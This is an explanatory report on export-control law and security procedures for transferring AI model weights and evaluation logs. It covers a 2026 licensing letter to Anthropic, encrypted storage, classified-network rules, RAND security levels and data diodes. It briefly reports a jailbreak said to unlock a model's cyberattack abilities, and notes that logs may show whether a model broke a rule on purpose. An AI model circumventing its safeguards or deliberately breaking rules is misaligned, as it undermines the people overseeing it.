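BIS also counts indirect access. Holland & Knight quote the rule's preamble, which extends the control to a data centre whose customer provides AI models (which the rule calls "SI" models, for super intelligence) to a company in one of those countries. If an American developer rents capacity in a foreign data centre, installs its weights there and sells access to Chinese-owned firms, the data centre might need a licence even if the weights do not. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To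 Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that BIS presumes a chip supplier knows of a prohibited use if the data centre can't or won't provide information about its customers. The data centre's operator will therefore want to know who the developer's customers are.

Data centres that already have their chips can also need a licence, because BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer.

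### What can still require a licence for weights

With 4E091 gone, the weights of a general-purpose model probably fall into *EAR99*, the class for items that are subject to the EAR but match no entry on the control list. This classification is an inference from the list. A model built for a specialised military purpose could match another entry. EAR99 items can go to most countries without a licence, but some destinations, uses and recipients require one.

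The strictest destination restrictions apply to embargoed countries, such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea. Russia and Belarus also face heavy restrictions.

Restrictions on use apply to all items, even ordinary ones. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the recipient will use the item for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, for certain missiles, or for military intelligence in listed countries. "Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by declining to ask. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025 BIS warned companies renting out computing power that training an AI model for a firm headquartered in China is a red flag for such uses. The warning concerned computing power, but an exporter giving finished weights to the same firm would have at least as much reason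 to worry.

The Entity List, the best-known restriction on recipients, names organisations that cannot receive some or all items subject to the EAR without a licence. In 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, then suspended that extension for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025)). PolicyRisk reports that BIS has since prolonged the suspension. A sender should still find out who owns the recipient, because the rule may return and a listed parent could end up with the files anyway.

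The Treasury Department separately administers economic sanctions, which can prohibit services as well as goods. A company that evaluates or hosts a model for a sanctioned organisation may break the law even if it sends that organisation no files.

### The letter to Anthropic

An is-informed letter is the least predictable of the remaining controls. BIS uses it to tell one company that specific exports need a licence. The requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter, without public notice or comment, and other companies may never learn of it.

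On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on the release of frontier models. Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, shortly afterwards. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an is-informed letter. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's alert *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models. This included making them available to any foreign person anywhere, even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

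The reported reason was a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safety restrictions. According to Mayer Brown, a US company had told senior officials that researchers could use the jailbreak to reach the models' unrestricted cyberattack abilities, including finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing working exploits. The law firm Steptoe gives a milder account, in which the jailbreak got the model to flag security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how someone could exploit a flaw. These accounts would justify quite different responses, and outsiders can't easily tell which is closer to the truth because Commerce never published the letter.

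Lutnick cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

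NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Anthropic switched off both models for every customer worldwide, including Americans, on the day of the letter. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign persons at such short notice.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in California that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the federal court in Washington to set the directive aside. Its complaint argued that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, worried about the precedent. "Who's to say they can't do this any other time against another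 company", he asked in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

Lutnick's second letter, sent on 26 June, exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not address Fable 5, so for a few more days Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5, the more restricted model, but not Fable 5, which was built for general release.

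Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called its return the start of a fragile truce. Under the terms Steptoe lists, Anthropic agreed to search for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use, and Commerce's AI laboratory tested the model's new safety filter. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US institutions, according to National Law Review's July article *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. That limit may have rested on an agreement, since Commerce had already lifted the order.

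Legion had dropped its suit by 7 July, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026). No judge had ruled on whether the letter was lawful. In August, a federal judge in California ruled largely in Anthropic's favour in a case about the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist the company, but that ruling did not resolve the export question.

The main difficulty in planning a transfer is that this sort of control doesn't appear in any public list. A recipient of weights should ask the sender to confirm in writing that no letter covers the model, and to report at once if one arrives. The developer needs a way to suspend access by person and by country. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users this way, it might have kept the models running for Americans.

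### Whether remote use is an export

The letter also raised the question of whether a developer has exported anything when a foreign evaluator sends prompts to a model in California and reads the answers.

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote access to software in the cloud as outside the rules as long as the provider transferred no software or technology to the user. The June letter departed from this by treating access through an interface as a release of the model. Mayer Brown calls this novel and thinks it would be the first time Commerce had controlled an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code.

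If that reading applied generally, keeping the weights in place would no longer prevent an export. A British institute testing an American model through an interface would be receiving an export, and a foreign evaluator whose questions ran in a TEE might be too.

Commerce's position has some merit, because a user who obtains working exploit code from a model has gained much of what makes the model dangerous without needing the weights. Mayer Brown suggests a narrow reading, that BIS was concerned only with such outputs. Under the ordinary rules, sending a model's answer abroad can already count as an export of any controlled technology it contains.

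The legal case against the letter still looks stronger. Lutnick used a military-intelligence provision tied to particular countries to require licences for every country, which Mayer Brown describes as unprecedented. ECRA defines technology as what is necessary to develop, produce or use an item, but the letter did not identify any item for which the models were necessary. Congress has also been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, and BIS supported it. That support is some evidence against the department's claim that it already has the power, but it isn't conclusive, because agencies sometimes ask for legislation to confirm powers they think they have.

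The House of Representatives passed the bill in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. It had not become law by 18 November, when WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) appeared. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

The November rule also leaves open whether access to a model is an export. It restricts remote computing by controlling the use of exported chips, so BIS did not need to call the access itself an export. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for all of these restrictions. For now, a foreign evaluator's ordinary use of an interface probably needs no licence unless a letter or a sanction applies. This is less certain for an evaluator who receives activations, gradients or a description of the architecture, because those are technical information,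 although they may well be EAR99 too.

### Encrypted files

Section 734.18(a)(5) of the EAR offers a way to keep some files abroad without exporting them. Sending, taking or storing technology or software is not an export, reexport or transfer if the file meets four conditions:

1. The contents are unclassified.
2. The sender uses *end-to-end encryption*. The file must stay encrypted all the way from the sender, or the sender's security boundary within one country, to the intended recipient or the recipient's equivalent boundary. No third party may have the means to decrypt it.
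3. The encryption uses modules that comply with the US standard FIPS 140-2 or its successors, together with key management that follows NIST guidance. Other methods qualify if they are at least as effective.
4. Nobody intentionally stores the file in a Country Group D:5 country, such as China, or in Russia. Data passing through a country on the internet doesn't count as stored there.

The sender and the recipient can be the same person, so the exclusion applies to backups. It does not apply if a cloud company encrypts the files on arrival and manages the keys itself, as many do by default. The company would then receive the data unencrypted or hold the means to decrypt it, and either violates the second condition. NIST scheduled the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to become historical in September 2026, so a new backup should use a module validated under its successor, FIPS 140-3.

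The regulations treat decryption keys and passwords as *access information*. Sending someone a key requires a licence if sending them the file would require one and the sender knows that sending the key would lead to an unauthorised release. A developer can therefore ship an encrypted disk to an allied country while waiting for a licence, provided it does not send the key. The important date for its records is the day it releases the key.

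Weights that run in a TEE abroad probably don't qualify. The processor has to decrypt them in a foreign country to use them, which is hard to describe as storage or transit, even though the host may never see them. A developer could argue that the TEE is its own security boundary and that nobody has received the weights. BIS has not adopted that argument in the regulation, and a developer shouldn't rely on it without written advice.

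The exclusion settles only the legal question, and delayed theft remains a risk for the foreign copy.

### Controlled information in a log

An evaluation log can need a licence even when the model's weights do not. Evaluators ask models for dangerous technical information, and the control list covers some of it, including certain technology for producing dangerous pathogens and for developing "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's protections. The intrusion software entry has exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks, but an evaluation transcript may fit neither.

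Much of what a model writes on these subjects comes from textbooks and public papers, and repeating published information in a log generally doesn't make it controlled. The hard cases are transcripts in which the model fills a gap in the published literature or combines known steps into a working procedure, and these are also the transcripts evaluators most want to show colleagues.

Other US rules may apply instead of the EAR. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover *technical data*, roughly the information needed to design, build or operate items on the US Munitions List. Unpublished technical data needs authorisation for nearly every foreign destination, and the ITAR have no equivalent of EAR99. Releasing technical data to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to every country where that person holds or has held citizenship,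 or holds permanent residence. The Iranian-born Canadian engineer counts as Canadian under the EAR but as both Canadian and Iranian under the ITAR. The ITAR have a similar exclusion for encrypted files, with its own list of forbidden countries.

The Department of Energy controls unclassified nuclear technology under 10 CFR Part 810. The rule covers assistance with reactors, uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel, among other things, and it applies to disclosures to foreign nationals in the United States. The department has authorised many transfers to listed countries in advance, but other transfers need specific approval. Nuclear-weapon design information may be classified from the moment it exists, in which case an export licence is not enough to permit its transfer.

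### Controls outside the United States

Other countries' laws can apply at the same time as US law. A company that forwards American weights from Germany to India has to satisfy both US reexport rules and EU export rules.

The EU's dual-use regulation, 2021/821, covers sending listed software or technology out of the EU electronically and making it available online to people outside it. Most transfers between member states need no licence. The regulation has no general deemed-export rule, so showing a file to a Chinese colleague in Paris is normally not an export, although restrictions on technical assistance can apply when weapons are involved. As of its 2025 update, the EU's common list had no entry for the weights of general-purpose models. National authorities can still require a licence for an unlisted item by telling the exporter that the item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction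 or to certain military uses, much like an is-informed letter. The regulation has no counterpart to the American exclusion for encrypted files, so a company should ask the national authority before assuming that an encrypted backup is exempt.

The UK's system has the same origins as the EU's and remains similar, but a transfer between the UK and the EU now counts as an export under both. British law also restricts some transfers within the UK if the sender knows the technology is for weapons of mass destruction abroad.

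China's Export Control Law of 2020 applies when controlled items are shipped across the border and when Chinese citizens or organisations provide them to foreign ones, so it can cover the same kind of disclosure as the American deemed-export rule. A separate catalogue restricts exports of certain AI technologies, including some for personalised recommendations. Chinese companies still publish many of their leading models. For example, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence in June 2026. The Chinese government evidently tolerates these releases for now, but a company that depends on future releases has no guarantee that they will be allowed.

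### Three transfers

**Weights sent to the company's own site abroad.** A Californian developer wants to copy the 1 TB example model to a data centre it owns in Singapore. This is an export, because the EAR have no general exemption for transfers within a company. The weights are probably EAR99, Singapore is not under an embargo, and the developer's subsidiary there is on no restricted list. If the subsidiary will run an ordinary commercial service and no letter covers the model, the developer needs no US licence for the weights. The developer would need a licence if a letter like the June one covered the model.

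The chips need a separate check. Since November, suppliers have needed a licence to export advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries, unless the recipient has a US parent and the supplier files monthly reports. The developer also has to add up the computing power the site provides to Chinese-owned customers, because a total above 12 million TPP would require a licence. If the Singapore office later sends the weights to Tokyo, that is a reexport, and the office has to repeat the analysis and check Singapore's own law.

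**An encrypted backup held abroad.** The same developer rents storage in Sweden for a backup of the weights. It encrypts the file in California with a validated module, keeps the only keys there and forbids the storage company from copying the data to China or Russia. Under section 734.18(a)(5), this is not an export, so the EAR require no licence.

But if a fire destroys the Californian copy and the developer wants to restore the model in Sweden, decrypting the file there for use would be an export, and the first analysis would apply. For EAR99 weights this would probably be a formality, but under a letter it could delay the recovery by weeks. If the developer instead brings the encrypted file back to California and decrypts it there, nothing leaves the United States unencrypted. A recovery plan should therefore state where decryption will take place.

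BIS might also use a letter to try to redefine what counts as an export, as it did in June for remote access. Under the text of the regulation, encrypted storage should still not count as an export, but a developer that receives a letter would be wise to ask BIS before making new copies abroad.

An engineer in the California office is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, and her manager wants her to analyse the log of 10,000 transcripts. Her nationality alone doesn't prevent this. If the tests were ordinary programming tasks, the log probably contains no controlled technology and she can read all of it.

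Suppose 200 of 10,000 transcripts record attempts to get help with pathogens or cyberattacks. If one of them contains unpublished controlled technology, letting a Chinese employee read it could be a deemed export to China and need a licence. A Canadian colleague might not need one for the same transcript, because the requirement varies by country. The company can give the Chinese employee the other 9,800 straight away and hold back the 200 until someone qualified has screened them. It should base such limits on the content and the licence requirement. A blanket ban on foreign staff would cause legal trouble, because US anti-discrimination law restricts the use of citizenship in hiring and job assignments.

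If the engineer moves to the London office and opens the log from there, the company is exporting the log to the UK, even if the file stays on a server in California and she only reads it on her screen. Because she is a Chinese citizen, the release may also count as a deemed reexport to China, so a licence that covers only the UK may not be enough.

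## Security rules for crossing the boundary

An export licence gives government permission for a transfer, but the organisation sending the file still has to decide who may release it and what they must check first. US rules cover both in some detail for classified networks. Few binding rules apply to ordinary commercial data centres, so developers there rely mainly on their contracts, their own policies and voluntary standards.

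### Whom the rules bind

The main US policy on moving data between classified and less sensitive networks is the Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015), or DoD Instruction 8540.01. It binds the armed forces and other defence bodies, and covers links between their systems and those of contractors or foreign partners. The department, whose newer name is the Department of War, still included the instruction, as revised in 2017, in its official list of issuances in September 2026.

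Companies that handle classified information must follow 32 CFR Part 117, which the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) added to the federal regulations. Part 117 applies to a developer once it receives or produces classified information as a contractor, licensee, grantee or certificate holder, not merely because it sells to the government. A policy from CNSS, the committee that sets security policy for US national security systems, governs removable media such as disks and USB sticks. It binds federal agencies and the contractors that run national security systems for them.

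Federal agencies also have to use SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. A private company has to use it only if a contract or certification requires it.

The laws that cover commercial models are much less specific. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to maintain an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, and the state can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own published framework, including commitments it made voluntarily. RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft are binding only if a company or its customer adopts them.

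### Leaving a classified network

A *high-to-low* transfer moves data from a more sensitive network to a less sensitive one. Under the defence policy, the transfer method determines who has to approve it.

Carrying the data across on a disk requires approval from the *authorizing official*, the senior person who accepts a system's security risk on behalf of a military service or agency. This official can appoint a substitute, who must hold at least the rank of colonel, Navy captain or the civilian equivalent. Only designated staff may make the transfer.

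A standing connection needs a *cross-domain solution*, a controlled device that inspects and filters data passing between networks of different sensitivity. The authorizing official must approve the system's operation, and a department-wide risk committee, or a group acting for it, must approve the flow of information between the two networks. The Department of Defense expects an organisation to use an existing shared service if one is suitable, and otherwise a device from an approved list. An unlisted device needs a letter of exception and a plan to replace it. In an emergency, officials can grant interim approval within 24 to 48 hours. The Director of National Intelligence's rules also apply to networks that carry top-secret intelligence.

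These devices replace a lot of manual work. In June 2025, DISA (2025), the Pentagon's IT agency, announced that it had approval to use one instead of "sneaker-net" methods such as burning CDs by hand. The Amazon device links the unclassified and classified parts of DISA's software-development service. The Army has a policy on renting cross-domain solutions from cloud companies for traffic in either direction, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army CIO Issues Cross Domain Solution as a Service Policy*.

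In manual transfers, the person who copies the files is a *data transfer agent*, whom the organisation has trained and authorised for this task. DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form* (2020), a template from the agency that oversees contractors' security, requires three signatures. The agent's manager makes the request, the agent accepts responsibility, and a security manager or officer certifies that the agent knows the relevant classification guides.

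That form authorises a person for named systems or contracts. A separate request covers the transfer itself. The *Request for Data Transfer/Removable Media Approval* (2011), from the Pentagon's administrative services agency, WHS, records the destination network and has spaces for the requester, a supervisor and a data transfer authority to sign.

The rules are stricter on SIPRNet, the US military's network for secret information, where computers by default can't write to removable media. According to STIG Viewer's *V 245834* (2026), a copy of a defence security checklist, the authorizing official has to approve each person who makes transfers, and the security manager keeps a list of those approved. Under an older checklist, the Defense Security Service's *DSS CTO 10 133 Guidance Checklist*, contractors have to get a letter from their government customer accepting the risk for named employees,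 so they can't give their own staff permission to copy files off the network.

Everything an agent copies from a classified system keeps the system's highest classification, even if the content is unclassified, unless the agent completes a high-to-low procedure. NSA policy (NSA/CSS, 2019) lets less sensitive data keep its lower classification only if staff write it to a brand-new disk and complete prescribed steps. The procedure establishes that the file contains nothing above the lower level, but only an official with declassification authority can change the classification of the information itself.

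These rules affect weights and evaluation logs very differently. DCSA's template lists plain text, HTML and three image formats as acceptable for the procedure, and a weights file is none of these. A reviewer also could not show that a trillion numbers contain nothing classified, particularly if someone had fine-tuned the model on classified documents. Weights changed in this way will probably have to stay on the classified network. If nobody has changed the weights since they arrived, there is little reason to bring them out, because the developer has an identical copy outside.

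Plain text is an acceptable format for a log, but one person would need about eleven working years to read all 10,000 transcripts. Staff on a classified network would therefore more realistically release a table of scores and a few transcripts.

Part 117 gives contractors much of the responsibility for preventing leaks. The current text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires a contractor that processes classified information on its own premises to appoint an information system security manager who is eligible for access to the most sensitive information on the system. The text also requires contractors that store classified material to maintain a way to deter and detect its unauthorised removal.

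The regulation in the eCFR forbids a contractor's employees from storing classified information at its overseas subsidiaries, and requires material for cleared employees abroad to travel through US government channels. A contractor therefore can't send a classified log directly to its London office, even if everyone there who would read it has a clearance.

### The controls that a transfer invokes

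SP 800-53 is a catalogue of controls with blanks for the organisation to fill in. For instance, a control may require two people to approve "privileged commands", but the organisation decides which commands those are. The table lists the controls most relevant to a transfer, with one possible way to fill in the blanks for the example log.

| Control | What it requires | Possible setting for the log |
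|---|---|---|
| AC-4, information flow enforcement | The system enforces approved rules on where information may go | Logs leave only by one designated route, after approval |
| AC-4(7), one-way flow | Hardware enforces the direction of flow | An outbound data diode |
| AC-4(15), detection of unsanctioned information | The organisation checks for specified content and blocks it | Passwords, confidential instructions to the model, weapons-related procedures |
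| AC-4(9), human reviews | People review specified flows under specified conditions | A person reads every transcript the automatic check flags, plus a random sample |
| AC-3(2), dual authorization | Two authorised people approve specified actions | The content reviewer and a security officer both approve the release |
| SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration | The organisation prevents data from leaving without permission and tests its defences | Outbound cap, with a quarterly attempt to smuggle out a dummy file |

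AC-4 leaves blanks for each organization to fill in, so a recipient learns very little from the statement "we comply with AC-4." A company could define unsanctioned information as computer viruses alone, and a transcript containing a working password would then pass the check. Anyone judging a transfer needs to ask for the filled-in values.

Human review can replace automatic filtering or add to it. NIST suggests human review for cases where software alone can't make the decision, which probably include many of the transcripts evaluators most want to share. NIST also warns that ordinary commercial products generally lack the more advanced filtering in the AC-4 family.

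SC-7(10) covers accidental leaks as well as theft. NIST's suggestions include watching for unusual traffic volumes and for *steganography*, which means hiding data inside ordinary-looking files. Filters are worth testing because one that has blocked nothing for a year may be broken.

Dual authorization protects against one dishonest or careless person. NIST recommends rotating the people involved so that the same two do not have time to conspire. It also asks organisations to consider what happens if public safety requires an immediate response. Each approver needs a named deputy, so that one person's absence does not delay the release of a log needed for an incident investigation. The deputy should not be the other approver, because one person could then give both approvals.

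### RAND's five levels

Developers and policymakers often describe weight security with a five-level scale from a 2024 RAND study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level is defined by the most capable attacker a system at that level is likely to stop.

| Security level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
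| SL2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime group or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A top state's highest-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels are points on a continuous scale, and the experts sometimes disagreed significantly. Each level describes how well an organisation protects the weights while it holds them. If a level 4 developer sends its weights to a level 2 evaluator, a thief can steal them by defeating level 2 security. The approval sheet should therefore state the destination's level.

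### The SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues turned RAND's top security level into specific requirements in March 2026. They want AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of choosing to. Version 0.1 of the requirements covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features. It keeps the text of the NIST controls and adds its own guidance and settings.

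The draft puts the company's most sensitive work on an *air-gapped* network, which has no connection to any outside network. This network can span several sites if the traffic between them passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. The weights stay in weight enclaves within the network. Each enclave is confined to one facility and has no direct network link to the others. Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave, and staff can't program interactively there.

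Each enclave also has a cap on outbound data, and anything too large for it has to travel on encrypted physical media. The example weights would therefore go from one enclave to another on a disk. The draft requires "appropriate physical safeguards" for the disk but does not specify them, so the developer has to write its own rules for couriers, seals and lost disks.

Organisations choose which actions need two people's approval, but the draft emphasises those that involve protected models or their encryption keys. At least one of the two must be a custodian of the weights, the most heavily vetted role. An organisation can enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic secret between the two people, so that neither can act alone. This is much stronger than a policy requiring two signatures, which an administrator can ignore.

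The draft is much less useful for deciding what may leave. It classes the outputs of protected models as critical assets because a rival could train an imitation on them, so an evaluation log needs protection. But its detailed guidance on AC-4 is about incoming data. The company has to hold outside data in a staging area, screen it for attacks on AI systems, such as poisoned training data, and have people review anything flagged. The draft doesn't specify who should read an outgoing log or what they should remove, and it has no procedure for giving weights to an outside evaluator or customer.

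To save outbound bandwidth, the draft proposes processing results inside the enclave, for example by removing the model's written reasoning or sending only aggregate scores. This is sensible for routine use, but in an investigation it could remove the most important evidence, since the reasoning may show whether a model broke a rule on purpose. The company should keep the full log inside the enclave and tell the recipient what it removed.

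### The EU code and developers' policies

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific than the AI Act. Signatories set a security goal that covers at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. This roughly corresponds to RAND's third security level, though signatories must also consider other attackers they expect.

The code asks signatories to keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy of unreleased weights. It also asks them to encrypt these weights in storage and in transit, decrypt them only into temporary memory for legitimate use, and audit who has access at least every six months. The register is particularly relevant to a transfer because a forgotten copy on an old disk is easy to steal. Signatories can use other measures that achieve the same goal. The code exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone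 can already download.

Developers' policies have varied widely. Nevo, who led RAND's study, criticised two of them in 2025 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He faulted Google DeepMind for planning only level 2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI for committing to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

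The criticism was fair but incomplete. Google DeepMind's framework at the time recommended security levels 3 and 4 for models that could greatly accelerate or automate AI research. OpenAI's framework listed types of control, such as access management, but set no measurable standard. Anthropic described more directly relevant measures when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, including limits on outbound bandwidth and two-person authorisation for access to weights. These were mainly meant to stop non-state attackers.

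Companies revise these policies often, so a recipient should ask for the version in effect on the day of the transfer. A policy describes only what a company intends to do, and its actual security may be weaker.

### Research speed against protection

Strict isolation slows research. Engineers who can't program interactively near the weights have to test and sign every change elsewhere. Training one model across several data centres usually requires constant traffic between them, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rules may make such training infeasible. They mention carrying training updates between sites on physical media once a day as an alternative, but call it speculative.

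Nevo estimates that a national programme of highly secure AI data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. He argues that companies will not spend enough on security by themselves, since they would suffer only part of the harm from a theft and would fall behind any rival that spent less. As a compromise, he proposes developing the tools now and deploying them when a model becomes important enough to need them.

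Delaying is reasonable for buildings and chips, but several measures that protect transfers are cheap enough to adopt immediately. If a company releases 200 logs a year and each approval takes two people half an hour, dual authorization takes 200 hours of work a year. A register of copies takes even less. A cap on outbound data is harder to judge because it can interfere with daily research, although traffic is more predictable at a site that only serves customers. A developer that can't afford level 5 can still adopt these measures, which would prevent some of the likelier failures, such as a careless release, but would not stop a determined state.

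### Who certifies the site

Under the SL5 draft, a company's chief security officer or site security manager certifies its secure facilities, whereas a government official does this for classified systems. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

Self-certification is faster and is available to companies with no classified contracts. Their security staff may also understand an AI data centre better than a government inspector would. Its weakness is that the security officer usually works for the executives who want the model released on time. Refusing certification could delay a product worth billions, and outsiders might never hear about the disagreement.

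Government accreditation is more independent, but it is slower and may rely on standards written for rooms full of documents. It still depends on insiders for daily work; at a defence contractor, the security manager who certifies data transfer agents is often a company employee. But that employee works under rules the company did not write, on a system that somebody outside the company authorised.

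For commercial weights, a sensible arrangement today would be for company staff to approve each transfer and for an independent assessor to inspect the sites and a sample of past approvals. A government customer moving weights onto a classified network should insist on its own accreditation of the destination.

### Two approval sheets

The two sheets below are invented examples, not official forms. They combine the signatures and destination details from the defence forms with the two-person rule from the SL5 draft. The requester starts the sheet before preparing any files. The approvers sign once to permit the preparation and again to release the exact files. Any change to the files, recipient or route cancels the approval.

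The first sheet covers a copy of the 1 TB weights for the Californian developer's own data centre in Singapore.

| Weights | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cargo | One copy of the approved release version, 1 TB |
| Origin and destination | Weight enclave in California to weight enclave in Singapore |
| Reason | Insufficient computing capacity in California to serve Asian customers |
| Why the weights must move | Remote access to California would not solve the shortage |
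| Legal check | Export lawyer confirms that no licence or is-informed letter applies, and signs with the date |
| Destination security | Independent assessor confirms protection at least equal to the origin's; date of inspection |
| Route | Encrypted disk with two couriers, because the file exceeds the outbound cap |
| Decryption key | Travels separately, after Singapore confirms that the disk's seals are intact |
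| First approver | Weight custodian, who did not request the transfer |
| Second approver | Chief security officer or named deputy |
| Limits | Approval expires after 14 days; staff destroy the disk after loading and add the new copy to the register |
| Final release | Both approvers check the file's hash against the approved version and sign the transfer manifest |

The second covers the log, which the developer wants to send to an outside evaluator in London. The developer holds back the 200 transcripts about pathogens and cyberattacks.

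| Log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cargo | 9,800 of 10,000 transcripts, slightly under 2 GB |
| Origin and destination | Test environment in California to the evaluator's restricted server in London |
| Reason | The evaluator will check the developer's scoring |
| Material held back | 200 transcripts, awaiting expert review; the recipient will receive their number and the reason |
| Legal check | Export lawyer confirms that the 9,800 contain no controlled technology |
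| Content review | Reviewer records the automatic check used, the number of transcripts people read and every deletion |
| Original | The complete log, including the model's reasoning, stays inside |
| Route | One-way link, within the outbound cap |
| Authorised readers | Five named evaluators; forwarding needs new approval |
| First approver | Content reviewer, who did not run the tests |
| Second approver | Security officer or named deputy |
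| Limits | Approval expires after 14 days; the evaluator deletes its copy on an agreed date |
| Final release | Both approvers sign the transfer manifest after the review, with the hash of the release copy |

If the log came from a US defence department classified network, the developer's two approvers could not release it by themselves. For a manual transfer, the sheet would also have to record the classifications of the system and the release copy, the authorizing official's approval, and the data transfer agent's name. The agent would have to complete the high-to-low procedure before anyone in London could receive the file as unclassified.

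## Choosing the transfer route

In the two approval sheets, the weights go to Singapore on an encrypted disk, while the log goes to London over a one-way link with an outbound cap. The routes differ mostly because the weights are larger than the log. A log leaving a classified network usually also needs a device that inspects its contents.

The table compares the four main routes for moving the 1 TB weights and the 2 GB log. The speeds are examples, given in megabits (Mbit/s) or gigabits (Gbit/s) per second, and real equipment varies widely.

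| Route | Time for weights and log | Return path | Inspection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data diode | 2.2 hours and 16 seconds at 1 Gbit/s, before repair data | None | None | The sender can't find out what went missing |
| Cross-domain solution | Depends on the filters; human review can add days | Blocked or filtered | Format and content | Harmful content passes if no rule describes it |
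| Network link with an outbound cap | 93 days and 4.4 hours at 1 Mbit/s | Usually open | None | A patient thief can take the weights in pieces |
| Encrypted physical media | About a day by air for either | Any disk that comes back | Before writing and after arrival | Someone can lose, swap or copy the disk |

An operator can combine these routes. For instance, the London log could pass through a filter and then a 1 Mbit/s diode. The filter should sit on the inner side of the diode, where nobody outside can send it anything.

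### Data diodes

A diode suits a site that sends out files regularly and can't risk letting anything in. In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) built one for about $70 from two fibre-optic converters and a splitter, whereas some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000. They taped over the receiving converter's transmit port so it could not send light back.

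Ethernet equipment won't start a link unless it detects a signal, so this design loops part of the sender's own light back to the sender. The sender's link indicator would therefore probably stay on even if someone unplugged the receiver.

Ordinary file transfers use TCP, a protocol in which the receiver confirms what it gets and the sender resends anything unconfirmed. TCP can't open a connection through a diode, because the receiver has to answer the first packet and the diode blocks the reply. Diode software therefore uses UDP, which sends packets without waiting for a reply. A lost packet can't be recovered unless the sender has also sent enough extra data to reconstruct it.

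The simplest *repair data* is a sum. The sender transmits packets A and B, then a third packet containing A + B. If A goes missing, the receiver recovers it by subtracting B from the sum. Larger codes divide the file into blocks and add several repair packets to each, each a different weighted sum of the block's data packets. Each missing data packet is an unknown, and each repair packet that arrives supplies one equation. With a well-chosen code, ten repair packets can restore any ten missing data packets in a block. The packets are numbered, so the receiver knows which ones are missing.

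Suppose the developer sends the 1 TB weights in 1,400-byte packets, and one packet in a million is lost. The file needs about 714 million packets, so about 714 are lost. Without repair data, the transfer is practically certain to fail.

Now suppose the sender adds ten repair packets to every thousand data packets, which increases the traffic by 1%. A block fails only if at least 11 of its 1,010 packets go missing. If losses are independent, the probability of this is

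$$P \approx \binom{1010}{11}\left(10^{-6}\right)^{11} \approx 3\times10^{-41}$$

Even across all 714,286 blocks, the chance of a single failure is negligible.

The calculation no longer holds if the losses come in bursts. If the 714 missing packets came in nine bursts of about 80, each burst would ruin at least one block, because ten repair packets can't replace 80 adjacent ones. The receiver would lack at most a few dozen megabytes, but the file's hash would not match, so nobody should run the model. In a log, one ruined block would damage about seven transcripts.

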